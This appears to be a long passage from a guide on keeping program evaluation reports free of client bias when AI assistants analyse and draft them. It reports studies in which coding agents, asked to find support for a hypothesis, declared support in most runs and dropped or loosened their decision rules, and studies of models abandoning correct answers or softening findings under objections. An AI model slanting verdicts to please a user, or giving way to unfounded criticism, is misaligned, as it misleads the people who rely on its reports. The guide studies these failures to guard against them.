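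Sometimes the client doesn't yet know what to look for, and the purpose of the analysis is to explore the data. The evaluator can then give the agent data on half of the people to explore and use the other half to test the one finding that looks most promising. This is an honest test, but the smaller sample makes real effects easier to miss. In the training study, the chance of detecting a 4-point effect would fall from about 44% to about 25%.

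The report or an annex should list every run, including those the agent carried out without being asked. The evaluator should also save the agent's own logs, because the contract's record of prompts and outputs won't be enough without them. Bertran and colleagues suggest going further by deliberately running many AI analysts and publishing the whole range of estimates. A client who likes the 6-point estimate would then have to explain why it is better than the others.

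Such a range isn't neutral, because it depends on which analysts produce it. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, one Claude model overwhelmingly chose one measure of market efficiency, while the other always chose a different one. A hundred runs of a single model may therefore agree closely just because that model tends to make the same choice. Written reviews by other AI models hardly reduced the disagreement. Showing the agents five highly rated reports did reduce it, but largely because the agents imitated them. Of the 87 agents that had used one measure, 62 switched to the one in those reports. If an evaluator gives an agent last year's flattering report as a template, the agent may copy its choice of outcome as well as its format.

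## Turning estimates into written findings

An evaluator who has registered the analysis and listed every run still has to turn the numbers into a sentence that a minister can read. The evaluator first reaches a *verdict*, the conclusion drawn from the estimates, such as "the course worked", and then decides how to word it. A *decision rule*, written before the analysis, sets out which estimates would justify which verdict.

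In the smaller training study, the estimate was 4 percentage points and the interval ran from −0.3 to 8.3. This result shows that the course worked if a positive estimate is enough, but not if the whole interval must be above zero. Without a written rule, the evaluator chooses between these standards after seeing the result, and usually knows which one the client would prefer. An evaluator who asks an AI assistant to "write up the findings" leaves that choice to the assistant, probably without noticing.

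### Verdicts that change while the estimates don't

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, measured estimates and verdicts separately. They asked two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5), to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analyzed. The six outcomes included support for public health care and housing. Each agent wrote a plan before running any analysis, and at the end had to judge the hypothesis as "support", "lack of support" or "not testable". Each agent completed 20 runs under each of three prompts.

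Under the ordinary prompt, 2 of the 20 Claude Code runs and 3 of the 20 Codex runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The human teams reported support at a similar rate, 8 of 72. But the agents had read in the prompt that an earlier study found no general effect, which may have made them less likely to report support.

The second prompt described the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The two agents' average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, a tiny shift away from the belief. Human estimates varied slightly more with the researchers' own views. Teams that opposed immigration averaged −0.013, and neutral teams averaged −0.001. Verdicts of support rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance.

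Gunsilius and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reported significant results that matched their assigned views on immigration. The two studies used different models and different measures. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all of a run's estimates, typically dozens for Claude Code, while Gunsilius and colleagues used only the one result each agent chose to report. An agent could run a balanced set of analyses and still report the one that suits its user.

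In the third prompt, the researchers told the agents to try several defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align" with the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be chance. But Claude Code concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20. A reviewer who compared only its estimates under the two prompts would have found almost nothing wrong. Codex concluded that the hypothesis was supported in 5 runs, up from 3, and its estimates also barely changed.

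The third prompt was blunt, and a run that reported "support" arguably complied with it, although the general instructions also said not to tune results. An evaluator who asks an assistant to "bring out the positive findings" is giving a similar instruction. The researchers never gave the third prompt to human teams, so nobody knows how many would have refused. Human verdicts don't follow closely from estimates either, since the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions across the 73 teams.

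### What happened to the decision rules

Claude Code often wrote decision rules without being asked. Under the ordinary prompt, 11 of its 20 plans contained one, such as requiring a significant negative effect on at least four of the six outcomes. When it was told to select supportive results, 8 plans contained a rule, and the number of conclusions that quoted one fell from 10 to 2.

Claude Code openly loosened its standard in only three runs. In one, it decided after seeing the results that it was enough for 16 of 18 estimates to point the right way. In another, it set aside the non-significant test that its plan called for and used an easier count. In the third, it raised its p-value threshold to 0.10. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore conclude that Claude Code mostly avoided rules instead of relaxing them. Reviewers would probably notice if "four of six" became "three of six", but they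 could easily overlook a missing rule.

However, leaving rules out of the plans explains little of the change in verdicts. Under the ordinary prompt, 2 of the 9 runs without a rule reported support, and none of the 11 with a rule did. At those rates, about 3 of the 20 runs under the third prompt would have reported support. But 18 did, so support must have come from at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule and at least 6 of the 8 with one.

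Some of those eight rules were probably easier to satisfy, since only 2 rules, down from 6, required a certain number of significant outcomes. The fall in quoted rules suggests that the agent also stopped consulting them when it wrote its conclusions. These numbers are small, and the paper's counts of plans with rules differ by one or two between sections. Still, an evaluator shouldn't assume that the report's verdict will follow a rule in the plan.

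An agent without a decision rule doesn't necessarily give in to pressure. None of Codex's ordinary plans had a section with such a rule, yet its verdicts hardly changed. Codex did become more likely to count the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures of immigration had a significant effect, doing so in 5 runs instead of 1. If the two tests are independent, accepting either result nearly doubles the chance of a false result in the desired direction, from 2.5% to about 4.9%, although the threshold for each test looks as strict as before.

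*AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the study, describes two Claude Code runs given the belief about immigration. In one, the plan required a significant effect on a combined index and four outcomes that pointed the same way, significant or not, while the corresponding ordinary run had required four significant outcomes and several extra checks. The agent then declared support with a p-value of exactly 0.050. In the other run, the agent correctly reported a lack of support but added that 16 of its 20 estimates were negative, which was consistent with the belief. A client could quote that remark and leave out the conclusion.

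### When the tone changes and when the facts do

Balani and Panda studied only the writing step. They gave a model a finished summary of results and changed only the instruction, asking for a neutral description, a completely honest assessment, brutal criticism, or the most persuasive positive case the evidence allowed.

The results came in four patterns: a real effect, a difference that another factor explained, a null result from a study large enough to be informative, and a null result from a study a fifth of that size. There were 30 responses for each combination, or 480 in total. An AI judge saw the correct interpretation and marked whether each response's conclusion was wrong and whether its tone was more positive or negative than a neutral restatement. The table lists the percentage of responses with a wrong conclusion, followed by the percentage with a changed tone.

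| Results | Neutral | Honest | Brutally critical | Seeking positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 97 / 100 | 3 / 47 |
| Difference explained by another factor | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 13 |
| Null result, larger study | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 7 / 100 | 0 / 90 |
| Null result, smaller study | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 70 / 100 | 100 / 97 |

The tone changed in more of these combinations than the conclusion did. The paper calls the tone measure "tone-only", meaning that the conclusion stayed correct, but this can't be true of every response it counts. When the model criticized a real effect, the judge marked 97% of responses as factually wrong and 100% as wrong only in tone. The judge scored the two questions independently, so many responses got both marks. The percentages imply 199 marks for tone, more than twice the 88 for a wrong conclusion. Without the overlap, between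 114 and 118 responses changed in tone alone, about 30% more than the number with a wrong conclusion.

The direction of the errors matters more for client pressure. The judge separately checked for responses that were more positive than the data justified. It found only 5 among the 480, although for 120 of the 480 the model had been told to make the strongest positive case. This is fairly good evidence that the model didn't readily present a failure as a success.

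The 100% in the bottom row mostly reflects unsupported claims of no effect, which a hopeful client would not want. When the model searched the small study for good news, it usually declined to claim an effect, but then called the result a clean or credible null. In the smaller training study, the equivalent error would be to write "the course had no effect on employment" when the data fit an increase of up to 8 points.

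The request for brutal criticism did more harm. The model cast doubt on the real effect by criticizing, for example, the sample size or how uniform the results were. It also drew the wrong conclusion about the small study 70% of the time. Balani and Panda give little attention to the 70% figure. They write that two other combinations account for nearly all the factual errors, but those two account for only 59 of the 88.

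The change in tone when the model looked for positives in the larger study's null result is harder to interpret, because at most 5 of the 27 affected responses can have been too rosy. They may instead have been more emphatic, since they contained fewer hedges (words such as "may" and "suggests") than the neutral responses. Or the judge may have failed to flag some overly rosy responses. Balani and Panda report no human check of its decisions and do not name the judge or the model it was judging.

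All 480 responses also describe only four invented sets of results, from an experiment on prompting AI rather than a public program. The high percentages show that the model reacted consistently to those four sets and may not carry over to others. In one set, another factor explained the difference, and the model never drew a wrong conclusion about it. The summary of that set marked every part of the experiment as having failed a robustness check, which may have left little room for interpretation. If so, evaluators could get more accurate drafts by adding the outcome of each check to the results table before asking for text.

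### Wording that changes without any pressure

An assistant can also make a finding sound more certain when nobody has expressed a preference. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Paraphrasing changed how certain the scientific findings sounded in 37.5% to 64% of cases, depending on the model. Rewriting them as newspaper copy changed it in up to 75%. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

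An AI judge made these comparisons too, but Belem and colleagues checked it against 129 people. The judge matched the group's average view somewhat better than a typical individual did. People often disagreed about which sentence sounded more certain, so many of the changes were probably slight. None of the five models was the best its developer offered, and stronger ones may do better.

Repeated rewriting can make findings sound even more certain. A Claude 4.5 model raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, though, most of the change came with the first rewrite. An evaluation finding may pass through a results chapter, an executive summary, a ministerial brief and a press release, and someone may use AI at each stage. "The course may have helped some trainees find work" could easily become "The course helped trainees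 find work."

People inflated findings long before they had AI. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which media reports inflated about 30% of scientific findings. Like overgeneralized summaries, inflated findings help the client mainly when the original result was favorable, and a small study of a popular program often produces tentative favorable results. Telling the models to preserve the original level of certainty reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

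Counting hedges is a poor way to check for overstatement. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out that confident language doesn't prove a claim is overstated, so someone has to compare the claim with its source. In Balani and Panda's study, a request for honesty reduced the number of hedges about as much as a request for positives did, but led to only 4 wrong conclusions in 120 responses. "The study did not settle whether the course raised employment" contains no hedge and is more accurate than "The course may have had promising effects."

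### One set of results, written two ways

Suppose the smaller training study had six main outcomes, and the evaluator had registered this rule: the report can conclude that the course worked only if at least four of the six improved significantly. One year after the course, the results are:

| Outcome | Course group | Comparison group | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained a qualification | 35% | 28% | +7 (2.9 to 11.1) |
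| Had a job interview | 52% | 46% | +6 (1.6 to 10.4) |
| In paid work | 46% | 42% | +4 (−0.3 to 8.3) |
| In full-time work | 31% | 29% | +2 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| Off unemployment benefits | 61% | 59% | +2 (−2.3 to 6.3) |
| Kept a job for six months | 24% | 27% | −3 (−6.8 to 0.8) |

Five outcomes point upward, but only two are significant, so the course doesn't meet the standard. A faithful finding could read:

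> The course significantly improved two of six outcomes, so it did not meet the standard of at least four set before the analysis. More people in the course group gained a qualification (35%, compared with 28%) and had a job interview (52%, compared with 46%). The results are unclear for paid work (+4 points, 95% interval −0.3 to 8.3), full-time work (+2, −2.0 to 6.0) and leaving benefits (+2, −2.3 to 6.3). Slightly fewer people in the course group kept a job for six months, but this result is also unclear (−3, −6.8 to 0.8). The study was too small to show whether the course raised employment.

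A slanted version can use the same figures:

> The course produced gains in five of the six areas measured. Participants were significantly more likely to gain a qualification (35%, compared with 28%) and to have a job interview (52%, compared with 46%). After one year, 46% were in work, compared with 42% of similar people who did not take the course. Although job retention will take longer to develop, these results show that the course is helping people move towards lasting employment.

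Every number in the second version is correct, so a reviewer who checked them all against the table would approve it. The differences are in the rest of the text:

| Slanted version | Faithful version |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the rule | Opens with the rule and the verdict |
| Counts five "gains" by direction | Counts two significant improvements |
| Gives 46% and 42% in work with no interval | Gives the interval and calls the result unclear |
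| Counts full-time work and benefits as gains without showing them | Reports both as unclear |
| Predicts that job retention will improve | Reports that it was 3 points lower, with the interval |
| Concludes that the course leads to lasting employment | Concludes that the study was too small to tell |

Five of six outcomes pointing upward is weak evidence that the course worked. If the course did nothing and the outcomes were independent, each would be as likely to point up as down, and at least five of the six would point upward about 11% of the time (7 in 64). In practice the chance is higher, because someone who finds full-time work also counts as being in paid work and will often leave benefits.

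The two significant results still belong in the report. If the course had no real effect and the six outcomes were independent, two or more would show significant improvements only about 0.9% of the time, so the course probably had some effect. But a course that awards its own certificate will raise qualifications almost automatically, and more interviews don't necessarily lead to more jobs.

The same table can be summarized with a slant against the program: "The course failed on four of its six outcomes, and participants were less likely to stay in work." The numbers are again right, but "failed" treats an unclear result as proof of no effect. A skeptical evaluator who asked for brutal criticism might well get this version.

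### Writing a rule that can settle the verdict

The client in this example could fairly complain that the rule was too strict. Suppose the course improved all six outcomes, and the study had a 44% chance of detecting each improvement, as it does for a 4-point rise in employment. If the outcomes were independent, at least four would be significant only about 24% of the time, so the course would usually miss the standard even though it worked. With an 80% chance of detecting each improvement, it would meet the standard about 90% of the time. The evaluator and client should do this calculation before the data arrive, because afterward any proposal to relax the rule will look like an excuse.

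A rule that counts only significant results also fails to distinguish paid work, which just missed significance, from full-time work, which wasn't close. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested AI models for the same problem by giving versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude descriptions of studies that differed only in the p-value, such as 0.049 or 0.051. The models tended to treat results on either side of the usual thresholds as different in kind, even when given the American Statistical Association's advice against relying on such thresholds. Those models are now old, and many human researchers make the same mistake.

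One alternative is to choose a main outcome and agree on the smallest effect that would justify the program's cost. Suppose that is 2 percentage points of employment. The rule can then specify the sentence that each result permits:

| Result for employment | Permitted sentence |
|---|---|
| Interval entirely above zero, estimate at least 2 points | "The course raised employment." |
| Interval entirely below 2 points | "Any increase in employment was too small to justify the cost." |
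| Anything else | "The study did not settle whether the course raised employment enough to justify its cost." |

The second sentence applies to the study of 40,000 people, whose interval is −0.8 to 1.2. The third applies to the smaller training study, whose interval is −0.3 to 8.3. This rule prevents the client from calling the smaller study a success and a critic from calling it a failure.

Some researchers already fix their wording in advance. Before running an experiment on prompt formats, Panossian (2026, *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM ...*) locked in the claims that each result would permit. Only 19 of 108 checks passed, so the registered verdict was "not supported". One measure improved significantly in part of the experiment, and Panossian reported the improvement and its size but kept the verdict. An evaluator can likewise report the two significant training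 outcomes and their sizes without changing the overall verdict.

Nobody seems to have tested whether an assistant keeps to permitted sentences under pressure. Since most of the Claude Code runs that had a rule still declared support when told to look for it, the evaluator should apply the rule by hand, which takes a few minutes for six outcomes. The assistant can then draft the text around a fixed verdict:

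> Begin with this sentence, unchanged: "The course did not meet the standard set before the analysis, which required significant improvements in at least four of six outcomes." Then report all six outcomes in the order of the attached table, each with its difference and interval. Call a result unclear if its interval includes zero. Do not add an overall assessment.

The last instruction is there because an assistant can follow the rule and still soften the verdict in the next sentence, as it did in the run where it mentioned the 16 negative estimates. The evaluator can write the overall assessment instead of the assistant. If the rule suits the data badly, the report should still give the rule's verdict, then explain why the evaluator disagrees.

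Interview findings need a simpler rule, because a word such as "many" can describe a wide range of numbers. If 18 of 60 trainees credited the course with helping them find work, a hopeful writer might put "many" and a skeptical one "only a minority". The evaluator can decide beforehand that "a few" means under 10%, "some" means 10% to 50% and "most" means more than half. The report would then read "Some trainees (18 of 60) credited the course with helping them find work", and readers could judge the number for themselves.

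## Handling the client's comments on the draft

Once the draft has a fixed verdict, the client reads it and sends comments, which often put in writing pressure that had only been hinted at before. In the four countries Pleger and Sager compared, the pressure ranged from requests for more positive wording to requests to misinterpret results, according to Social Science Space. The same list of comments may also correct a real mistake. An evaluator who pastes the whole list into an AI assistant and types "Please revise the report to address these comments" is asking it to treat requests to distort the findings the same way as legitimate corrections.

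### Four kinds of influence

Pleger and Sager classify influence on evaluators by its direction (does it improve or damage the evaluation?) and its explicitness (does the client exert it openly or indirectly?). The four combinations are betterment, undermining, support and distortion. In the training study, they could look like this:

| | Improves the evaluation | Damages the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
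| Open | Betterment: an official points out that the draft gives the wrong length for the course | Distortion: an official asks the evaluator to cut an unwelcome result |
| Indirect | Support: the department hands over attendance records early | Undermining: the department keeps proposing amendments until the report misses the spending review |

It can be hard to tell which type a request belongs to. In their survey of US clients, Schmidli and colleagues measured distortion by asking whether clients might demand that evaluators shorten certain results, and undermining by asking whether the clients' amendments delayed the evaluation. Yet most reports could be shorter, and a delay may be worthwhile if the amendment fixes an error. Schmidli and colleagues acknowledge that even a request for a more positive presentation can be constructive if it removes a factual mistake.

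The model therefore includes three questions: whether the client is aware of exerting influence, whether the consequences would lower the evaluation's quality, and whether they would violate scientific standards. The more often the answer is yes, the more destructive the influence, and the question about standards matters most. It is also the easiest to answer from the draft and the data. An evaluator can rarely know what an official was thinking, and deleting a result removes it from the report even if the official only meant to tidy up.

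### Which changes to accept

*How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* welcomes feedback that doesn't distort the findings, but notes that some evaluators may see pressure to make any change as an attack on their independence.

A series of correct changes can still bias a report. Suppose a draft contains ten mistakes, five that make the program look better and five that make it look worse. The client points out four of the damaging mistakes and one of the flattering ones, and the evaluator corrects all five. The report now has fewer errors, but four of the remaining five make the program look better, even though nobody asked for anything improper.

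It is better to accept the client's corrections, since refusing them would leave ten mistakes in the report, and then check the favorable findings just as closely. Leeuw and Pleger (2023) call this combination of resisting destructive influence and staying open to constructive influence "evaluator resilience" in *Evaluation Capture, Evaluator Resilience, and the Need for Competencies of Evaluators*.

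Evaluation firms often see exchanges with clients over a draft as normal. Itad's *The complex reality of evaluation independence* describes "a healthy amount of back and forth" with the British aid department over findings. Itad wrote this in response to concerns that funders were exaggerating their impact or gagging evaluations, and it does a lot of work for the British government. It therefore has reasons to view the relationship favorably, though its description may still be right.

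### What an assistant does with an objection

A request to "address" the comments implies that each one deserves a change. The assistant often has the draft and the comments but not the data, so it can only change the wording and can't find out who is right.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes this behavior in teams of AI agents that wrote reports. When the writing agent had to respond to criticism, it softened its claims and added qualifications instead of reconsidering the analysis. Its first drafts had hedged about as much as reports from teams without a hierarchy, so the extra hedging came from the revisions. In an evaluation, most of the new hedges would probably fall on the unfavorable findings, since hedging a favorable one would hurt the client and Morris and Clark found that the pressure is usually to report better news.

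The best-known study of how models respond to objections is now mainly of historical interest. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024, including ChatGPT-4o, 500 algebra questions and 500 medical ones. They then objected to each answer, arguing for a wrong answer if the model was right and for the right answer if it was wrong. Each objection had four versions. The mildest only contradicted the model, and the others added a claim of authority, then a justification, then a citation with an abstract.

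Fanous and colleagues counted 58% of the responses as sycophantic, but that figure includes every change of answer. The model moved to the right answer in 44% of responses and to a wrong one in 15%. The study's counts imply that about 10% of the changes in algebra were to a wrong answer, compared with 48% in medicine. A model can rework an algebra problem after an objection, but it has no such procedure for medical advice or for deciding whether "promising" is a fair description of a course.

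The study also reports a "persistence" of 78.5%, the share of cases in which the model's behavior changed at most once over the four objections. If its behavior had varied at random, the share would have been 50%. Models that gave in therefore tended to keep giving in. Bare contradictions led to the most corrections, and objections with citations led to the most new errors. An evaluator should be especially careful with a comment that refers to "recent internal research" but doesn't attach it.

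This evidence comes from tasks very different from drafting a report. An algebra answer is either right or wrong, but in a report a model can give in by adding "somewhat" or by moving a finding to an annex. In *SycEval* the objections came from the user, whereas an evaluator passes on objections from somebody else, such as a program official, who may have information that neither the evaluator nor the model has.

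### Newer tests

Newer models often keep their answer when someone objects once. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with objections that contained no evidence, such as "That's baseless." The models kept their claim in 65% of 32,340 replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in only 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

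The models also validated the user in 85% of replies, for example with praise or an apology, and most of the replies that apologized kept the original claim. A polite reply to a client therefore doesn't mean the finding has changed. The 18% of claims that the models softened are more worrying for a report, because a busy evaluator could easily miss the same kind of change in a paragraph. Two human experts who classified a sample of replies agreed on what had happened to the claim only 69% of the time, mostly because they differed on how far the model had revised it.

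Models give in more often when the objections continue. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played a user who was wrong about an everyday fact, such as how traffic lights detect cars. It never conceded, and it sent four commercial models a new argument each turn. The models had endorsed the false claim in 25% to 51% of conversations within 5 turns, depending on the model, and in 65% to 97% within 25 turns. GPT-5.6 Terra held out best and Gemini 3.1 Pro worst. In a few percent of conversations, the model had been wrong from the start.

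Emotional appeals weakened the model's position most often, in 44% of the turns that used them, compared with 20% for appeals to logic and 22% for plain contradiction. Comments on evaluation reports often contain emotional appeals, because officials care about their staff.

An evaluator who works through a long list of client comments in one conversation with an AI may easily reach 25 turns, even if the contract limits the client to one or two rounds of comments. Starting a new conversation for each disputed finding would probably help, though Tang and colleagues didn't test this.

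### When an objection helps

An objection can also lead a model to correct its own mistake. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, Qwen3-4B, corrected 12% of its wrong answers when its replies were limited to 96 tokens (word fragments), and 43% when the limit was 1,024. It also abandoned more of its right answers under the higher limit, 14% compared with 8%. Overall, the objection lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points under the lower limit, which could be chance, and raised it by 5.7 points under the higher one.

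Whether objections help depends on how good the answers were to begin with. If *a* is the share of answers that were right, *c* the share of wrong answers the model corrects and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

With Qwen3-4B's rates for long replies, accuracy improves only if fewer than about 76% of the answers were right to begin with. A careful draft should be more accurate than that. If it has 100 findings, 95 of them right, and someone objects to all of them, a model with these rates would correct about 2 of the 5 wrong findings and make about 13 of the 95 right ones wrong.

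Clients don't object at random. By the same formula, an objection without evidence does more good than harm if the disputed finding has at least a 24% chance of being wrong. A current commercial model would have a different threshold, and nobody has measured it for reports. But the formula explains why the same assistant can improve a rough first draft but harm a checked one. Lee's results also suggest asking the assistant to explain its reasoning before it proposes new wording.

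### Objections to a finished report

The test closest to an evaluator's situation comes from Google. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, gave five Gemini models 20 finished pieces of professional work, such as reports and calculations. Fifteen were sound but received mistaken criticism, and the other five had a flaw and received a valid correction.

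The models spoiled the sound work in 41 of 75 trials (55%). In another version, the model wrote down its main claims, the evidence for each and how confident it was before seeing the criticism. It also had a rule to keep a well-supported claim if the objection was vague and check it if the objection was specific. With this record, the models spoiled the sound work in 9 of 75 trials (12%) and fixed 23 of the 25 flawed pieces, compared with 24 without it.

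The timing of the record made most of the difference. When the models wrote the same record after reading the criticism, they spoiled 34 of the 75. Bui suggests that by then they were already discounting their earlier checks. Telling a model to stand firm was a poor substitute for writing the record first. In a separate test with academic questions, stronger instructions to stand firm made the models reject more of the valid criticism too.

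The choice of model mattered at least as much. The two Gemini 3.5 models spoiled 29 of 30 sound pieces without the record, while the newest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, spoiled none of 15. With only 15 trials, however, its true rate could be as high as 18%, and in one test of code review it reversed about 9% of its correct judgments. All the criticism was artificial and usually brief, whereas a real client often mixes good and bad points in one comment.

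An evaluator can copy the method with little effort by listing the main findings, with a source and confidence level for each, before opening the client's comments. If an AI assistant will help with revisions, the evaluator should put the list into the conversation first.

### Five comments on one draft

Suppose the department reads the draft of the smaller training study, which reports six outcomes and concludes that the course did not meet the standard set before the analysis. It sends these comments:

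| Comment | Type of influence |
|---|---|
| "Twelve trainees had jobs that reached the tax records late. Please count them as employed." | Betterment, if the same correction covers both groups |
| "The northern center closed for two months after a flood. The report should mention this." | Betterment |
| "'Did not meet the standard' is crushing for staff who gave this course everything. Please write 'made promising progress'." | Distortion |
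| "Please remove job retention. The result isn't significant and will only confuse readers." | Distortion |
| "People left their jobs because they found better ones, so lower retention is a sign of success." | Unclear until someone checks |

The factual correction could do the most damage, though it looks the most harmless. With 12 more trainees in work, the employment rate in the course group rises from 46% to 47.2%. The estimate becomes 5.2 points, with an interval of about 0.8 to 9.6, so the result is significant. But the department only knows about its own trainees. If the updated tax records also show 10 late jobs in the comparison group, its rate rises to 43% and the estimate falls to 4.2 points, with an interval of about −0.2 to 8.6, so the result is unclear again. The evaluator should get the updated records for all 2,000 people, have the assistant rerun the registered analysis, and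 ask it to list every sentence and table that the new figures affect.

The report should mention the flood once the evaluator has confirmed the dates. The instruction to the assistant should be narrow: "Add this sentence to the chapter on delivery: 'The northern center closed for two months after a flood.' Do not link it to the results." Without that last sentence, the assistant may well write that the course achieved its results "despite" the flood, which implies that it would otherwise have done better. That may be true, but it needs evidence, such as a comparison with the other centers.

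The request to soften the verdict relies on an emotional appeal, so the evaluator should leave the part about the staff out of the prompt. The assistant can still check whether the wording is unfair: "Does this sentence claim anything that the attached table and decision rule do not support? If so, quote the words." The client could fairly have objected to "failed badly", but "did not meet the standard" is the result the rule produced, so it stays. The report can praise the staff's work elsewhere if the interviews support that.

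When the client asks to delete the job retention result, the evaluator can check whether the client's reason applies to other results by asking the AI, "A reader suggests leaving out results that are not significant. Which of the six outcomes would this remove?" Besides job retention, it would remove paid work, full-time work and leaving benefits, so only the two successes would remain. The department probably doesn't want to lose the 4-point rise in paid work, and pointing this out may settle the matter politely. Some deletions are legitimate, such as removing a quotation that would identify a trainee.

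The department may be right that people left for better-paid jobs. However, the retention estimate was −3 points with an interval of −6.8 to 0.8, so there may be no real difference to explain. If the evaluator wants to test the explanation, the assistant can help work out what the tax records would show if people had left for better-paid jobs and what they would show if people had lost their work. The evaluator can then compare earnings in both groups and label the analysis as unplanned. If there is no time or data for this, the report can state that the department offers this explanation and that the study did not test it, but the assistant shouldn't rewrite the finding to fit it.

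All five comments are open requests. Undermining is more likely to show in the pattern of comments, such as when the client raises the same objection again in a third round or sends forty new points the day before the deadline.

### Separating the decision from the rewriting

In each of these cases, the evaluator decides what to change before the assistant revises anything. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) describes software built on a similar idea. The software splits a review into single points and passes only the approved ones to the AI agent that writes the report. In an evaluation, a person should do the approving, because an AI filter could also favor the client.

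The assistant also needs to leave the rest of the draft unchanged, which is hard. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing tasks in 52 professional fields. Even the best, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. Not all such changes are random. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an AI edit that removed the drawbacks from an essay about self-driving cars. AI edits also changed the emotional tone of essays much more than human edits did, especially without expert feedback to guide them.

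A final instruction for the training report could be:

> Make only the changes listed below. Leave every other sentence, number and heading exactly as it is. If a change would make another sentence wrong, list that sentence at the end instead of editing it.

The evaluator should then compare the two versions with ordinary software that highlights every difference. This takes minutes and doesn't rely on the assistant's account of what it changed.

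### Helping a junior evaluator resist

AI may also make it easier for a junior evaluator to refuse a senior official. An assistant with access to the report's sources can quickly trace the findings to their evidence:

> For each main finding in this draft, list the table, interview passage or document that supports it, with the page number. If you cannot find a source, write "no source found". Do not suggest new wording.

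The junior evaluator checks the references and can then answer the official with a table and page number instead of an opinion. If no source turns up, the official may be right, and the sentence needs to change. Ideally, the evaluator runs this prompt before the comments arrive, for the same reason that Bui's models did better with an early record.

Replies that give evidence may also be more persuasive. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) examined how authors answered reviewers at a large AI conference. Precise answers backed by evidence were most strongly associated with higher scores, while vague or defensive answers had little effect. But authors with better papers probably also had better evidence, and an official whose program is at stake is harder to persuade than a reviewer.

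Finding the evidence doesn't remove the pressure. Leeuw and Pleger list methodological and communication skills among the things that make an evaluator resilient, and an assistant can help with both. But they also list personal integrity and structural independence. A junior evaluator whose manager wants the next contract may still be told to change a sentence that the sources support.

Nobody seems to have tested whether such help makes human evaluators better at resisting pressure. Bui's experiment comes closest, but its subjects were AI agents, which have no careers at risk. A proper test could give junior evaluators the same draft and the same mixture of valid and mistaken comments, and give a random half of the evaluators an AI-made list of sources. It would have to count the valid comments they rejected as well as the mistaken ones they accepted, because an evaluator who tells the AI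 "The client is trying to whitewash this" may get a confident defense of a sentence that is wrong.

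## Checking a draft for bias toward the client

Once the evaluator has answered the client's comments, someone who did not write the report should check it for bias. This reviewer could be a colleague, an outside expert or an official from an independent evaluation office. The table lists five checks from quickest to slowest, with rough guesses at how long each would take for a short report on the smaller training study.

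| Check | Time | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match every claim to its estimate and decision rule | An hour or two | Wrong numbers, claims with no estimate, verdicts the rule does not permit | Slant in the analysis behind the estimates |
| Compare the summary with the body | An hour or two | Unwelcome findings that the summary leaves out or softens | Slant that runs through the whole report |
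| Have someone who doesn't know the client's wishes draft the findings | Half a day | Slanted wording and emphasis | Slanted estimates |
| Run a paired-prompt test | A day | An assistant that responds to the client's wording | Bias that both prompts share |
| Rerun the analysis with several models | Several days | Results that depend on one model's choices | Bad data, and errors common to all the models |

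### Reading the draft against the results

The reviewer numbers each claim in the findings and writes beside it the estimate, its interval and the relevant part of the decision rule. In the slanted version of the training report, this would expose both the claim of "gains in five of the six areas measured" and the prediction about job retention.

The reviewer then looks for each registered outcome in the text, because a result that the report omits won't appear in a list of its claims. This check would show that the slanted version never gives the job retention figures. The reviewer should also apply the registered decision rule from scratch. In the immigration experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, one Claude Code run that had been given a belief about the answer used a looser rule, and its result met that rule with a p-value of exactly 0.050.

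The summary needs its own check because more people will read it. In the UN reports, the difference between evaluations commissioned by operating units and by central offices was larger in the summaries than in the main text. The best check is whether the summary includes every registered main outcome, whatever the result. Comparing the proportion of favorable findings in the summary and the body is less reliable, because a good summary contains the most important findings, not a random sample. Suppose the body has six favorable findings and six that are unfavorable or unclear, and the summary includes five favorable findings and one of the others. A random selection of six would include five or more favorable findings only about 4% of the time, but the favorable findings may have been more important.

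For the third check, a colleague drafts the findings from the results table, the decision rule and a plain description of the program, without seeing any of the client's emails or comments. Wherever the two drafts differ, the evaluator has to point to the estimate that justifies their own wording. An AI assistant in a new conversation with its memory off can do the colleague's job more cheaply, though perhaps less well.

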